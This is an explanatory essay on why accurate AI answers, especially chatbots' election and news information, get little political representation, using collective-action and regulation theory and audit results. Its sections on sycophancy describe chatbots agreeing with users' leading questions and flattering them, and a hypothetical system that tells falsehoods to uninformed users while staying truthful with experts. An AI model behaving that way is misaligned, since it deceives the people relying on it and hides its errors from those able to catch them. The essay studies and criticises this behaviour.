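# Why the public's interest in accurate AI information has little political representation

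## Accurate AI answers as a public interest

People now routinely look things up using AI chatbots and the AI summaries above search results. About half of US adults use chatbots and roughly a quarter use them every day, according to Pew Research Center figures in States United's *AI and Elections* (2026), an audit of how ChatGPT and Google's AI summaries handle voters' questions. Nearly all of these people want accurate answers, as do many who never use a chatbot but live among people who do. Political scientists and economists have long argued that an interest fares badly in politics when a great many people share it but each has only a little at stake. The argument bears directly on AI information quality, which is how accurate, complete, well sourced and honestly qualified an AI system's answers are.

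Suppose a voter moves to a new state in the summer of 2026 and asks a chatbot for the last day to register, and the chatbot gives the date from 2024. Many states set the deadline a fixed number of days before Election Day, which fell on November 5 in 2024 and falls on November 3 in 2026, so the date is two days too late. The voter submits the form a day before that date, which is a day after the real deadline. In November, a poll worker cannot find the voter's name. Nobody at the polling place knows about the chatbot, and the voter, who remembers submitting the form on time, blames the county.

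This voter is hypothetical, but the parts of the story have occurred separately. *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni, 2026) put voters' questions about ten states to six leading chatbots, and one model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, gave 2024 election dates 15 times. *Generating Confusion* (Linzer, Aboulafia and Harper, 2024), a test of chatbots on voting with a disability, recorded a wrong registration deadline from GPT-4. Voters can also end up confused at the polls without using AI. The Texas Tribune reported that Hannah Murry, a student in Corpus Christi, filled out a paper form at a registration drive, learned at an early-voting site that she was not on the rolls, and left confused and frustrated.

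The opposite error is even harder to notice. Nevada has allowed same-day registration since 2019, yet four of the five chatbots tested for AI Democracy Projects' *Seeking Reliable Election Information* (2024) said that registration closed weeks before Election Day, as Fortune (2024) reported. New York's attorney general also found chatbots giving wrong deadlines and warned that people might fail to register because they believed it was too late, according to LI Life Politics' *AG Warns Voters of Using AI Chatbots for Election Information*. Someone who gives up for that reason never files a form, so there is no failed registration to prompt questions.

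### What a good answer requires

Accuracy, the plainest part of AI information quality, means that the claims in an answer match the facts at the time of the question. For example, Arizona voters once had five business days after Election Day to fix a mail-ballot signature that officials could not match, but for the 2026 elections they had five calendar days. Five of the six models that de la Fuente and colleagues tested gave the old rule.

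An accurate answer can still cause someone to lose their vote if it leaves out a step. De la Fuente and colleagues therefore kept a separate category for answers that were correct at their core but could lead to a rejected ballot, a missed deadline or a refusal at the polls. Utah, for example, asks mail voters for a four-digit identification number, but in 2026 officials could still count a ballot without one by verifying the signature. Of 12 answers to a question specifically about the number, 10 mentioned this fallback. Of 36 answers to three broader questions about voting by mail, nine mentioned the number and only four explained the fallback. Voters who didn't know to ask about the number therefore probably got worse answers than those who did.

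Sourcing is a separate matter from accuracy. The two most accurate models in the 2026 audit were GPT-5.5, which cited the fewest sources, and Gemini 3.5 Flash, which cited the most, although answers with no sources were much worse than the rest. A good source lets readers check the answer. States United found no factual errors in its second round of tests in early 2026, but ChatGPT mentioned the state's official election website in only about two in five answers. Someone could read a correct account of how to register and never reach the page where they can do it.

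Honest qualification means expressing doubt where there is reason for it. De la Fuente and colleagues repeatedly found definite answers to questions whose true answer depended on the county, a recent court ruling or the voter's circumstances.

Accuracy is a property of an answer. Truthfulness and honesty are properties of the system behind it, and Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues (2021), in *Truthful AI*, give them precise meanings alongside a third term, "undeluded":

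- Truthful: for every statement S, if the system states S, then S is true.
- Honest: for every statement S, if the system states S, then the system believes S.
- Undeluded: for every statement S, if the system believes S, then S is true.

An honest and undeluded system is truthful, since it believes whatever it states and whatever it believes is true. Honesty alone guarantees much less. If a model's training data ended before a state changed its deadline, the model may hold the old date and repeat it, and the result is an honest falsehood. (What it means for an AI system to "believe" something is unsettled. Evans and colleagues suggest looking for beliefs that predict the system's behavior where it acts competently and that correspond to the computations producing that behavior.)

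Evans and colleagues recommend that rules aim at truthfulness, because an outsider can check a statement against the world without knowing what goes on inside the model. A rule that demanded only honesty would also leave a loophole, since training that rewards both honesty and some useful falsehood could produce a system that believes the falsehood. No system can be right every time, so they propose that systems avoid negligent falsehoods, which are statements that are unacceptably likely to be false when the system could feasibly have recognized this. A wrong registration deadline from a chatbot with web access would usually be negligent, because the state publishes the date. The case of Arizona's signature rule is less clear, because De la Fuente and colleagues suspect that the models shared a lack of current, easily found information, and Evans and colleagues would not penalize a system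 misled by its sources.

A measure of quality has to include completeness, because a system that makes no statements passes both tests. In the 2024 tests of disabled voters' questions, for example, Gemini 1.5 Pro had the lowest rate of incorrect information of the five models, but it declined to give a substantive answer about half the time. Linzer and colleagues counted these evasions as failures because a voter who gets no answer may not get to vote, though they allowed that silence is sometimes better than a misleading reply.

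Sycophancy is an AI system's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. If the voter had written "I still have two weeks to register, right?", a sycophantic system would have tended to agree. Even a true answer can be sycophantic if its statements are chosen to please. Evans and colleagues' wider notion of broad truthfulness rules this out, because it also requires a system to avoid misleading people with true statements and to be open about the limits of its knowledge. They judge it too vague to enforce, so the standard that is easiest to police falls short of what users need. The evidence on sycophancy in election answers is thin. All six models in the 2026 audit mostly rejected false claims in leading questions, but each test was a single question with no earlier conversation, and de la Fuente and colleagues caution that longer exchanges could go worse. CyberScoop also listed answers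 that flatter users based on their past chats among the reasons for voters to be careful.

### Private benefits, public benefits and hidden quality

When an AI gives someone a correct deadline, much of the value goes to that person. Economists call that part a private good, because one person enjoys the benefit and can keep it from others. One person can use a public good, such as street lighting, without leaving less for others, and it is hard to exclude anyone from it.

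Accurate AI answers are also partly a public good. Democracy Reporting International, which tested the four most popular chatbots before a European Parliament election, warned that wrong answers can deter people from voting or make them miss deadlines, and so can affect the outcome as well as the individual's right to vote. The outcome binds even people who never asked a chatbot anything. Trust is another shared resource. Evans and colleagues point out that if people cannot tell true AI statements from false ones, disbelieving the falsehoods means disbelieving the truths too. Errors can also spread, because journalists, campaigns and election officials now use AI for research and drafting. A mistake in one answer can end up in an article or a voter guide, where other readers and other AI systems find it.

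Corrections spread in the same way. If Arizona's officials make the new signature deadline easy to find, every chatbot that searches the web can pick it up, and every user of those chatbots gains. Much of the benefit of the officials' work goes to voters who never visit their site and to companies that contribute nothing to its upkeep.

Effects of this sort are externalities, costs or benefits that fall on people outside a transaction. The transaction here is between a voter and a chatbot's developer, and neither has much reason to consider how a lost ballot affects the candidate it would have gone to or the people the winner governs. Better answers also seem to cost more to produce. Across the five models for which de la Fuente and colleagues had cost data, the average cost of an answer ranged from under 2 cents to 17.5 cents, and the share of complete answers was 51 percent for the cheapest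 model and 86 percent for the most expensive. Five models are too few to establish a general rule, but a company choosing what to put in a free product faces a real expense.

Competition could still settle the matter if users moved to the most accurate chatbot, but they would have to know which one that is. Diners can judge a restaurant meal by eating it, but buyers of a credence good cannot judge its quality even after using it. Car repair is an example, because a driver can tell that the car runs but not whether it needed the new part. Some errors in AI answers are easier to detect than others. A voter given the wrong polling-place address finds out on arrival, while one given the wrong deadline sees that something failed but not why. Other errors go unnoticed. Every model in the 2026 audit, in English or in Spanish, gave the outdated answer that a missing or incorrect date on the envelope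 could by itself void a Pennsylvania mail ballot. A 2025 court ruling had ended that rule. A voter who read that answer, dated the envelope carefully and voted successfully would have thought the chatbot had done well.

The voter could open the state's website, and States United urges people to do so. But a chatbot is of little use to people unless they trust at least some of its answers without checking them against the official page. Evans and colleagues think conversation can help somewhat, because a user can ask follow-up questions about a doubtful claim, provided that the system already deserves a minimum of trust. They also warn that a system that adapts to each user could give falsehoods to those who know least about a subject and the truth to those who know most, so the people able to expose the falsehoods would never see them.

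### Interests, capture and representation

The public's interest in accurate AI answers is diffuse, meaning that very many people share it and each has little to gain or lose. The voter in the example did lose something important, but beforehand that voter was one of millions with a small chance of getting a bad answer on a question that mattered, and afterward the voter did not know that AI had played a part in the loss. The developers' interest is concentrated, because a rule on accuracy would fall on a small number of companies, each with much to gain or lose and able to estimate what it would pay. People with small stakes rarely organize to match them.

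Some people, however, have a large stake in accurate AI answers. Election officials have to deal with voters whom chatbots misinform. Francisco Aguilar, Nevada's secretary of state, took part in the 2024 chatbot tests and told reporters that the wrong answers scared him. Disability rights organizations helped Linzer and colleagues write their questions. Such groups may speak for a much larger public that does not press for accuracy itself.

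Regulatory capture steers regulation toward the interests of the regulated industry and away from the public's. Goanta, Aletras and colleagues (2023), in *Regulation and NLP (RegNLP)*, contrast two families of theory about why regulation exists. Public interest theories assume that well-meaning officials correct market failures, such as sellers knowing more than buyers. Private interest theories assume that individuals and groups pursue their own advantage, which explains why regulation can fail the public. Goanta and colleagues see a risk of capture by the most visible academic voices as well as by industry. Evans and colleagues add a danger specific to rules about truth, that political interests could take over whatever body judges AI statements and use it for propaganda or censorship. People who strongly want accurate answers may therefore not want a government office to certify them.

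Here, an interest has political representation when the people who hold it, or others acting for them, can get the matter onto the agenda of a legislature or agency, be heard when officials write the rules, and trigger enforcement when a company breaks them. Having one of these powers does not bring the others. New York's attorney general warned voters about chatbot errors, for example, but the warning placed no duty on developers. As for the agenda, de la Fuente and colleagues observe that enacted and proposed US state legislation on the most advanced models concentrates on catastrophic risks such as cyberattacks and mass casualties, while disclosure about the reliability of election answers remains voluntary.

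The main formal channel for being heard in the United States is notice and comment. Under the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, an agency proposing a rule generally has to publish it and let anyone send written comments, often for 30 or 60 days. The agency must consider the comments and explain its final decision, and a court can strike down the rule if the agency ignored a significant objection. Because comments are not counted as votes, a single memo with good data may influence an agency more than thousands of identical letters, which favors whoever can afford to gather the data. In the European Union anyone can comment too, but the best-known consultations concern laws that the Parliament and the Council later amend, and the European Commission's duty to respond rests more on its own guidelines than on a statute that a commenter could enforce in court. The Commission's 2021 consultation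 on its proposed AI Act received 303 contributions, 52 percent from businesses and business associations and 17 percent from nongovernmental organizations, as Goanta and colleagues report.

The theory of collective action predicts that the public will be weak on all three counts: it will be hard to get accuracy on the agenda, companies will dominate the record when agencies write rules, and few people will be able to enforce the resulting rules. The prediction could be wrong, because officials who answer to voters may take up the cause without organized pressure, and nonprofits already pay for audits that also benefit people who don't fund them. The public could also be poorly represented but fairly well served if developers improve their answers for their own reasons. The fall in factual errors that States United recorded between late 2025 and early 2026 is consistent with that possibility,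 so better answers alone are not evidence that anyone was listening to the public.

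## Theory: why small stakes shared by many go unorganized

Between 1957 and 1980, Mancur Olson and several other American economists and political scientists worked out why people can find it harder to act on a shared interest when many others share it. Social scientists had long assumed that people with a common interest would act together to advance it, as Olson (1965) complained in *The Logic of Collective Action*. If that were true, accurate AI answers would have a powerful constituency, since nearly everyone wants them.

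### Why voters stay uninformed

The economist Anthony Downs (1957), in *An Economic Theory of Political Action in a Democracy*, assumed that parties want office for its income, prestige and power, and that they offer policies to get votes. If information took no time to find and absorb, the governing party would weigh every citizen's preferences equally, because each has one vote. But it does take time, and people have reason to seek information only while they expect the gain to outweigh the time spent.

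A voter's expected gain from being well informed is the chance that their vote decides the election multiplied by what they would gain if the better party won. If that party's victory is worth $1,000 to a voter and the chance is one in a million, being well informed is worth a tenth of a cent. Downs concluded that most citizens do best to learn only what they pick up in passing, from conversation or the car radio, and called this rational ignorance.

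A well-informed electorate would benefit most people, because parties would have to serve the majority or lose. But citizens receive that benefit whether or not they inform themselves, and no one person's reading can bring it about. Governments get around a similar problem in national defense by taxing everyone. Downs saw no equivalent for political knowledge, because it is hard to measure and no rule sets how much each citizen should have.

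Lobbying requires more knowledge than voting, because a lobbyist has to design a policy and answer opponents who know the subject well. Few people can do that in more than one or two areas, and they usually choose the area their income comes from. Someone who earns money from one trade and spends it on hundreds of things has much more to gain from the rules of that trade than from the rules on any one of those things. Downs therefore expected democratic governments to favor producers over consumers, and gave tariffs as a notorious example.

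AI companies are producers in this sense, and their users are consumers with many other things to think about. Unlike Downs's voters, users may not know that they have lost anything when they get a wrong answer. Shoppers who overpay because of a tariff at least see the price. The free information on which Downs's voters rely now includes AI answers, and a person with no reason to research a policy has little reason to check what a chatbot says about it.

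### Why members of a large group don't pay

Olson extended the argument from information to joint action in general. Olson (2008), in the dictionary entry *Collective Action*, gives the example of farmers who would all gain from a tariff on their crop. If the tariff passes, every farmer gets a higher price, including those who paid no dues to the organization that lobbied for it. One farmer's dues are also very unlikely to decide whether it passes. A self-interested farmer therefore keeps the money and free rides, enjoying a shared benefit without helping to pay for it. Olson stressed that this holds even when everyone in the group agrees on the goal and on how to reach it. Unanimous survey support for accurate AI answers would thus be poor evidence that anyone will organize to get them.

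Group size matters partly because it divides the benefit. If an industry has two identical firms, each gets half the gain from any lobbying it does, and each notices whether the other is contributing, so they can bargain. If a group has a million identical members, each gets a millionth, and nobody notices whether any one of them pays. Olson's condition for a member to provide the shared benefit alone is

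F > C / V

where V is what the whole group would gain, C is what the benefit costs to provide, and F is the share of V that goes to that member. Olson called a group privileged if at least one member has reason to provide the benefit even while paying the whole cost. Lecture notes from UC San Diego use industries with a few dominant firms as the example. A group is latent if it is so large that no member's contribution makes a noticeable difference to the others.

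Members of small groups also usually stop contributing before they have done as much as would be best for the group, and those with the most at stake carry more than their share of the cost. Olson called this imbalance the exploitation of the great by the small. An AI company with much more to lose than its competitors may pay for lobbying that also helps them.

Large groups do organize if they can compel people to contribute or offer selective incentives, which are benefits only contributing members receive. Some unions have made membership a condition of employment. US farm organizations collect most of their dues by deducting them from rebates that farm cooperatives pay, and medical associations offer journals, referrals and insurance. People join for these reasons, and the organization's lobbying is a by-product.

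Olson observed that no major country has a majority of its consumers in organizations that work mainly for them. Chatbot users have no common workplace or profession to organize around. A group could try to attract members by sharing its chatbot accuracy ratings only with them, but any member could post the ratings online, and the public would benefit more if everyone could see them.

### A worked example

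Suppose, using invented numbers, that 50 million people use AI assistants and wrong answers cost each of them $4 a year, or $200 million in total. A proposed rule would prevent these losses but cost five developers $30 million a year each, or $150 million in total. The rule is worth having, because it would save users $50 million a year more than it would cost the firms.

Suppose campaigning decides whether the rule passes, and each dollar spent raises the chance of the outcome its donor wants by one in five million, so that $5 million settles the matter. A user who gives $20 raises the rule's chances by four in a million. If the rule is worth $4 to that user, the expected gain is $0.000016, less than two thousandths of a cent. A firm that would lose $30 million under the rule can spend $1 million to lower the rule's chances by 20 percentage points, for an expected saving of $6 million.

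| | User who loses $4 and knows it | User who loses $4 but perceives $0.40 | Firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number in the group | 50 million | 50 million | 5 |
| Perceived stake of each | $4 | $0.40 | $30 million |
| Perceived stake of the group | $200 million | $20 million | $150 million |
| Contribution | $20 | $20 | $1 million |
| Change in the chance of the preferred outcome | 4 in a million | 4 in a million | 1 in 5 |
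| Expected benefit to the contributor | $0.000016 | $0.0000016 | $6 million |

The user's $20 brings users as a group an expected $800, but nearly all of that goes to the other 49,999,999 users. If every user gave ten cents, they would raise the whole $5 million and each would get $4 back. But no user has a selfish reason to give the dime, because a single dime changes almost nothing. The firms win even though they have less at stake in total than the users do.

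In this example, a dollar of campaigning pays for itself only if the donor has more than $5 million at stake. Olson's condition gives the same result. The campaign costs 2.5 percent of what users would gain, far more than each user's 0.000002 percent share of the gain. It costs 3.3 percent of what the firms would save by defeating the rule, less than each firm's 20 percent share. The firms have this advantage because there are few of them. If the same $150 million were spread across 150 firms, each would have $1 million at stake and a dollar of lobbying would return 20 cents, so the firms, like the users, would not lobby.

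Now suppose that users notice only a tenth of their losses, so that each perceives a loss of $0.40. The return on a $20 donation falls by nine-tenths, which matters little because it was already negligible. But users now believe they have only $20 million at stake in total, against the firms' $150 million. When users knew their true losses, an organization that somehow collected from all of them could have outspent the firms. Now even perfectly organized users would not think the rule worth its cost. Besides solving the free-rider problem, somebody would have to show users what wrong answers were costing them.

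Real campaigns differ from this one in ways that help each side. The first $20 of real lobbying buys nothing, because expertise and access cost far more, but users have 50 million votes. *Regulating AI* (Callander, 2025) lists money as one of four sources of an interest group's political power, along with the votes it can deliver, the public's sympathy for it and where its votes are located.

### What officials gain from regulating

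In *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), George Stigler argued that industries, as a rule, acquire the regulation they live under and that it operates mainly for their benefit. In his account, an industry gives a political party votes and resources, such as campaign contributions, and in return the state can offer subsidies, barriers to new competitors, measures against substitute products and price controls. People now routinely cite the article for regulatory capture, although Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"* that Stigler never used the phrase in it.

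Stigler argues that voters don't resist favors to industries because small losses aren't worth the effort of discovering. Oil import quotas cost the United States at least $5 billion a year at the time, roughly $25 a person, and Stigler was sure that informed voters would have rejected them in a direct vote. But voters choose representatives who decide many issues. A politician who refuses favors to ten industries makes ten determined enemies, and the people who benefit from each refusal hardly notice.

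Stigler tested this reasoning on the weight limits that states set for trucks in the early 1930s. Trucks competed with railroads mainly over short distances, so Stigler expected stricter limits in states where the average rail haul was short, and looser limits where farmers owned many trucks or the roads were good. The data fit, and the three factors accounted for about half of the variation among states in the limits for four-wheel trucks and a quarter for six-wheel trucks. The evidence was weaker in a test on the licensing of 11 occupations. Stigler expected states to license an occupation earlier if it was larger and more urban, but more than half of the estimates were statistically insignificant, and many of those pointed the wrong way. Posner (1974), in *Theories of Economic Regulation*, judged the economists' version of capture theory the most promising available, but found significant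 weaknesses in both the theory and the evidence.

An AI accuracy rule would fit Stigler's thesis if the largest developers wanted it, as they might want a certification process too expensive for new competitors. Drawing on Stigler and Olson, Dickinson argues in *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) that laws written specifically for AI will tend to favor large technology companies, and would rather rely on general law, such as the law of fraud and injury. Stigler's thesis doesn't settle whether that is the better approach. ProMarket's *George Stigler 50 Years Later* (2022) calls the evidence of political distortion overwhelming but rejects the conclusion that regulation is always worse than the problem it addresses.

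Sam Peltzman's *Toward a More General Theory of Regulation* (1976) explains why an industry seldom gets everything it wants. Peltzman's regulator sets a price, p, to maximize political support, M(p, π), where π is the industry's profit. A higher price loses support among consumers, and a higher profit gains support from the industry. Profit rises with price up to the level a monopolist would choose. The regulator raises the price until the support lost from consumers equals the support gained from the industry:

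−∂M/∂p = (∂M/∂π) × (dπ/dp)

Profit is at its maximum at the monopoly price, so a small cut from that price costs the industry almost nothing. The cut still pleases consumers, so the regulator makes it. Consumers therefore have some influence even without organizing, as long as they notice the price.

The same reasoning applies to accuracy if the regulator sets a permitted error rate instead of a price. Developers' profits peak at some error rate, beyond which they would lose more in customers than they save on checking answers. A regulator who wants some support from users will demand slightly fewer errors than that, because the first improvements cost developers little. But if users can't detect errors, the improvement wins no support, and the regulator leaves the rate where developers would have set it. An article on Peltzman's work in Chicago Booth's *Unintended Consequences* recalls that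 the economist Michael Mussa, who served on Ronald Reagan's Council of Economic Advisers, called truth one more special interest in Washington, and a poorly funded one.

### Where an accuracy rule fits in Wilson's table

The political scientist James Q. Wilson thought capture theory too simple. In the late 1970s Wilson sent students to study government agencies and test it, according to Contemporary Thinkers' *The Politics of Regulation*, and in 1980 Wilson published a book of case studies under the same title. DeLong (1982), in *Models of Regulation*, reports that Wilson compared a single explanation of regulatory politics to a single explanation of disease. Wilson instead sorted policies by whether their costs and benefits were concentrated or diffuse, and expected a different kind of politics in each case:

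| | Concentrated benefits | Diffuse benefits |
|---|---|---|
| **Concentrated costs** | Interest group politics: organized groups fight each other, as unions and employers do over labor law | Entrepreneurial politics: someone has to mobilize the public against organized opponents, as with car safety rules |
| **Diffuse costs** | Client politics: a small group quietly gets a favor at everyone's expense, as with many occupational licenses | Majoritarian politics: most people expect to gain and most expect to pay, as with Social Security |

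The accuracy rule in the invented example has diffuse benefits and concentrated costs, so it falls under entrepreneurial politics. Stanford GSB's slides *Wilson/Lowi typology and examples* (2001) use the closing of loopholes as an example. Such proposals usually fail because a few opponents have strong reason to fight and millions of beneficiaries have little reason to help. They can pass when a policy entrepreneur, a person or small group who takes on the work of organizing for a diffuse interest, uses a scandal or crisis to get the public's attention and put the opponents on the defensive.

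After a law passes, public attention moves on and the policy entrepreneur takes up other causes, while the new agency deals every week with the companies it regulates. For AI accuracy, Wilson's typology therefore suggests long periods without any rule, occasional strict legislation after something goes badly wrong, and then a gradual weakening as officials work out the details.

As Gustavsson (1980) explains in *Types of Policy and Types of Politics*, Wilson classified changes in policy, so two proposals about AI accuracy can belong in different parts of his table. Dickinson fears that large companies will shape the law to suit themselves. This would be client politics, in which certified developers gain a protected market and the public pays a little more for less choice. A rule requiring developers to license news articles to improve their answers would set publishers against developers,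 which is interest group politics.

DeLong reports an objection from the legal scholar Peter Schuck, who asked what happens when nobody knows how the costs and benefits will fall. This is often the case with AI. Until someone writes a standard, developers can't say exactly what it would cost, and nobody can say how many errors it would prevent. The uncertainty probably hurts users more, since a developer with $30 million at risk can pay for an estimate. The evidence for the typology is also modest. The book's nine case studies were not selected according to any particular plan, and DeLong found them too unsystematic to fully convince readers who weren't already inclined to agree.

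### Objections to the theory

Melnick, a political scientist at Boston College, explains that Olson's reasoning implies lawmaking will systematically neglect people who want clean air. Each of them gains only a little from it, while the costs fall on relatively few companies. Yet Congress passed a strong Clean Air Act in 1970. Diffuse interests can find advocates, and the ways they do so might also work for AI accuracy.

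Policy entrepreneurs benefit personally from serving the public. An attorney general who exposes a dangerous chatbot gains publicity and perhaps votes, and a reporter gains readers. Stigler accepted that a political party would organize a very large group, such as farmers. But entrepreneurs need a harm that people can see and blame on someone. The voter who used the wrong registration deadline blamed the county. So entrepreneurs will tend to take up dramatic failures, such as a chatbot that gives lethal medical advice, and neglect ordinary mistakes that may do the public more harm in total.

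Olson's theory allows for wealthy patrons. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* explains that a small part of a group may gain enough to pay for a benefit that everyone shares. In the invented example, a foundation that valued each dollar saved by users at just over 2.5 cents of its own money would find the whole $5 million campaign worth paying for. That threshold is low, and in a country of millions somebody may well meet it. But if the firms were willing to spend their full $150 million to defeat the rule, the foundation would have to value users' dollars at 75 cents each to match them. A patron also chooses which errors to address and can stop paying at any time.

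Groups formed for other purposes don't have to organize from scratch to work on AI accuracy. The disability rights organizations that helped write questions for the 2024 chatbot tests didn't need to recruit members who cared about AI, because their existing members needed correct information about voting. Unions, patients' associations and libraries could do the same with little extra effort. But they will focus on their own members' concerns, and no existing group represents someone who gets a wrong answer about a parking fine. Accuracy also has to compete with each group's main issues.

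Some people contribute because they think it is right. Elinor Ostrom, who studied how communities manage shared resources, notes that Olson's claim became known as the "zero contribution thesis," yet people do contribute to many causes. In the example, the campaign could be funded by just one user in 200, or 250,000 donors giving $20 each. Each donor would be spending $20 to bring other people $800, which is worthwhile for anyone who cares even slightly about strangers.

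Olson responded partly by narrowing the claim. *The Logic of Collective Action* is about groups with economic aims, and Olson thought its theory was not particularly useful for studying religious and philanthropic organizations. How well the theory applies here therefore depends on whether a campaign for accurate AI is more like a farm lobby or a charity. Even as a charitable cause, accuracy may attract little support, because donors who want to help strangers can choose among thousands of charities, and a chatbot's outdated answer about a ballot rule is less moving than a hungry child.

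Rivalry between firms can give the public an ally with money. Stigler's truck study was about an industry that used the state against a competitor, and such rivals sometimes protect consumers too. If one of the five developers already met the accuracy standard and expected to win $40 million of business from the others, spending $1 million in favor of the rule would bring it $8 million. Callander suggests that policymakers keep the AI industry divided, so that it cannot unite to overwhelm them and its members reveal useful information by lobbying against each other. Gunnar Trumbull uses the term legitimacy coalition for an alliance of activists, officials and some firms around a shared public-interest argument. However, the firm will want the standard that it already meets. Callander also warns that early companies can use their political power to obtain standards that favor their own technology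 and keep out better approaches.

### What would count against the theory

These arguments allow so many exceptions that people can use them to explain almost any outcome after the fact. If no accuracy rule passes, they can say that users failed to organize. If a strict rule passes, they can credit an entrepreneur, and if developers welcome it, they can say that developers captured it. The arguments are worth testing only where they rule out some outcome in advance.

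If Downs's reasoning holds for AI, few users will check answers, notice errors, or consider AI accuracy when choosing chatbots and politicians. Experiments and surveys can test this. Evidence that ordinary users reliably detect errors and leave less accurate chatbots would count against it. Such evidence would also weaken the case for regulation, since companies would already gain users by making their chatbots more accurate.

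Olson's argument implies that few organizations will work on AI accuracy, and that they will depend on grants or on dues that people pay for some other reason. A handful of foundation-funded auditors would be consistent with that. An organization with hundreds of thousands of members who paid dues for years only to improve AI answers would be strong evidence against it.

Lobbying records and public comments are evidence of whose views are heard. All the theories except perhaps Wilson's predict that companies will outspend consumer groups by more than their stakes would justify, and that the gap will grow as the issues become more technical. The changes an agency makes between its proposal and its final rule are better evidence than the number of comments from each side. If agencies repeatedly moved toward what consumer groups had asked for, with no scandal and no rival company pushing the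 same way, that would be hard to explain with either Stigler's or Olson's theory.

Other evidence could distinguish the theories. A lasting rule that cut the profits of every large developer and helped no competitor would count against Stigler but not against Wilson. Peltzman's model would be weakened if users plainly noticed errors and regulators still demanded no more accuracy than developers had already chosen. Tripartism, which gives public interest groups a formal role in regulation alongside the regulator and the firm, would test Olson's theory, because it provides by law the organization that his latent groups lack. If tripartism changed nothing, a lack of organization was probably not the main obstacle.

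The public's silence is hard to interpret, because people are also silent about things that do them little harm. If wrong answers cost each user 40 cents a year, the rule in the example would cost $150 million to save $20 million, and users would be right to ignore it. Users can't settle whether their losses are closer to 40 cents or $4, because under the theory they don't notice most of them. Finding out requires counting the errors and tracing whom they hurt.

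## Audits and lawsuits: who is harmed by wrong answers and who can act

Since 2025, broadcasters, nonprofits and physicians have asked the AI systems that the public uses thousands of questions and scored the answers. No study of similar scale has traced the errors to the people they harmed. The closest substitute is the record of lawsuits and complaints, which includes few ordinary users with small losses.

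### News

In the Reuters Institute's 2026 survey, 10 percent of respondents worldwide used AI chatbots for news, up from 7 percent a year earlier, according to Advanced Television's *Trust in news hits record low* (2026). Among people under 35, the share was 16 percent.

*News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), which represents public broadcasters, is one of the largest audits of the answers such people get. In May and June 2025, 22 public media organizations in 18 countries put 30 questions that audiences had asked, such as how many people died in the Myanmar earthquake, to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. Their journalists rated 2,709 answers for accuracy, sourcing, context, separation of opinion from fact, and whether the assistant had added its own opinions to the broadcaster's reporting. They marked each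 answer as having no issues, some issues or significant issues on each point.

The journalists found at least one significant issue in 45 percent of the answers. Sourcing was the most common problem, and 31 percent of answers had a significant sourcing fault, such as a citation that did not support the claim. Twenty percent had significant accuracy problems, which is probably closer to how often a reader would come away with a wrong fact. Gemini had a significant issue in 76 percent of its answers, mainly because of its sourcing, while the other three assistants averaged about 34 percent. Excluding sourcing problems, 48 percent of answers about whether Donald Trump was starting a trade war had a significant issue, compared with 9 percent of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup.

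The raters had a stake in the result because they worked for organizations that want more control over how assistants use their journalism, but as journalists they were also well placed to catch misquotations of their own reporting. Each question asked the assistant to use the broadcaster's own sources where possible, which may have led to more attribution faults than an ordinary question would. In the BBC's share of the answers, 37 percent had a significant issue, down from 51 percent in a similar test it had run some months earlier.

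In the EBU's press release for the audit, *Largest study of its kind shows AI assistants misrepresent news content* (2025), the broadcasters urged regulators to enforce existing law and said they were looking for ways to continue the research on a rolling basis. For *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026) wrote 2,100 multiple-choice questions from BBC stories over two weeks in February 2026 and put them to six chatbots, usually within a day of the stories' publication. Four chatbots scored above 90 percent, GPT-5 scored 85 percent, and GPT-4o mini, an older and smaller model, scored 69 percent.

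Those scores look far better than the broadcasters' results, but a chatbot can pick the right option out of five and still write an answer with a bad citation or missing context. When Suzgun and colleagues removed the answer options on one day in April, the best systems' accuracy fell 11 to 13 percent. When a question contained a small false detail, as people's questions often do, models that had scored 88 to 96 percent on well-formed questions scored between 19 and 70 percent. The weakest accepted the invented fact 64 percent of the time. Accuracy was also lower in Hindi, at 79 percent compared with 89 to 91 percent elsewhere, and chatbots answering in Hindi cited English Wikipedia more often than any Hindi news outlet.

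### Voting

De la Fuente and colleagues conducted the most detailed audit of chatbots' answers about voting, for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a nonprofit research group. For each of ten US states, they wrote 15 ordinary voter questions and five leading questions built on false or misleading claims. In June 2026 they asked six chatbots every question once in English and once in Spanish, collecting 2,400 answers. For the ordinary questions, they first used official sources to compile everything a complete answer would need. An AI model compared each chatbot's answer with this reference to flag likely problems, and then seven analysts assigned the scores by hand.

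Of the 900 English answers to ordinary questions, 71 percent were accurate and complete, 16 percent were incomplete or unclear, 6 percent were outdated and 6 percent were otherwise inaccurate. De la Fuente and colleagues conclude from the last two groups that 12 percent of answers could meaningfully mislead a voter. That figure may be too low, because they intended the incomplete category for answers that could cause a voter to make a mistake. But they also describe some incomplete answers as only lacking useful detail, so the share of answers that could keep someone from casting a valid vote is probably between 12 and 29 percent.

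Meta's Muse Spark model twice gave Election Day as November 4 instead of November 3. Several answers suggested that anyone could return another voter's ballot, which can be a crime in some states. Chatbots also told Minnesotans that the witness to an absentee ballot had to be a registered Minnesota voter or a notary, although since 2024 any adult US citizen has qualified.

In Spanish, only 55 percent of answers were accurate and complete, and every model did worse than in English. Omissions accounted for about 64 percent of the decline. Spanish speakers more often got the right core answer without the deadline, exception or list of documents they needed to act on it. When asked whether people could vote by mail in a given state, the chatbots gave complete answers 77 percent of the time in English and 42 percent in Spanish. Answers for states with more Spanish speakers were not noticeably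 better. The gap nearly disappeared on the leading questions, where the chatbots rejected the false claim 91 percent of the time in English and 89 percent in Spanish. Fact-checkers have written a great deal about those claims, while much less exists in Spanish about topics like Ohio's rules on provisional ballots.

These rates are not national estimates. De la Fuente and colleagues chose the ten states partly because their rules had recently changed or were in dispute, and chatbots are most likely to be out of date in such states. They also asked each question only once, and reached five of the six models through developer interfaces instead of the apps that voters use.

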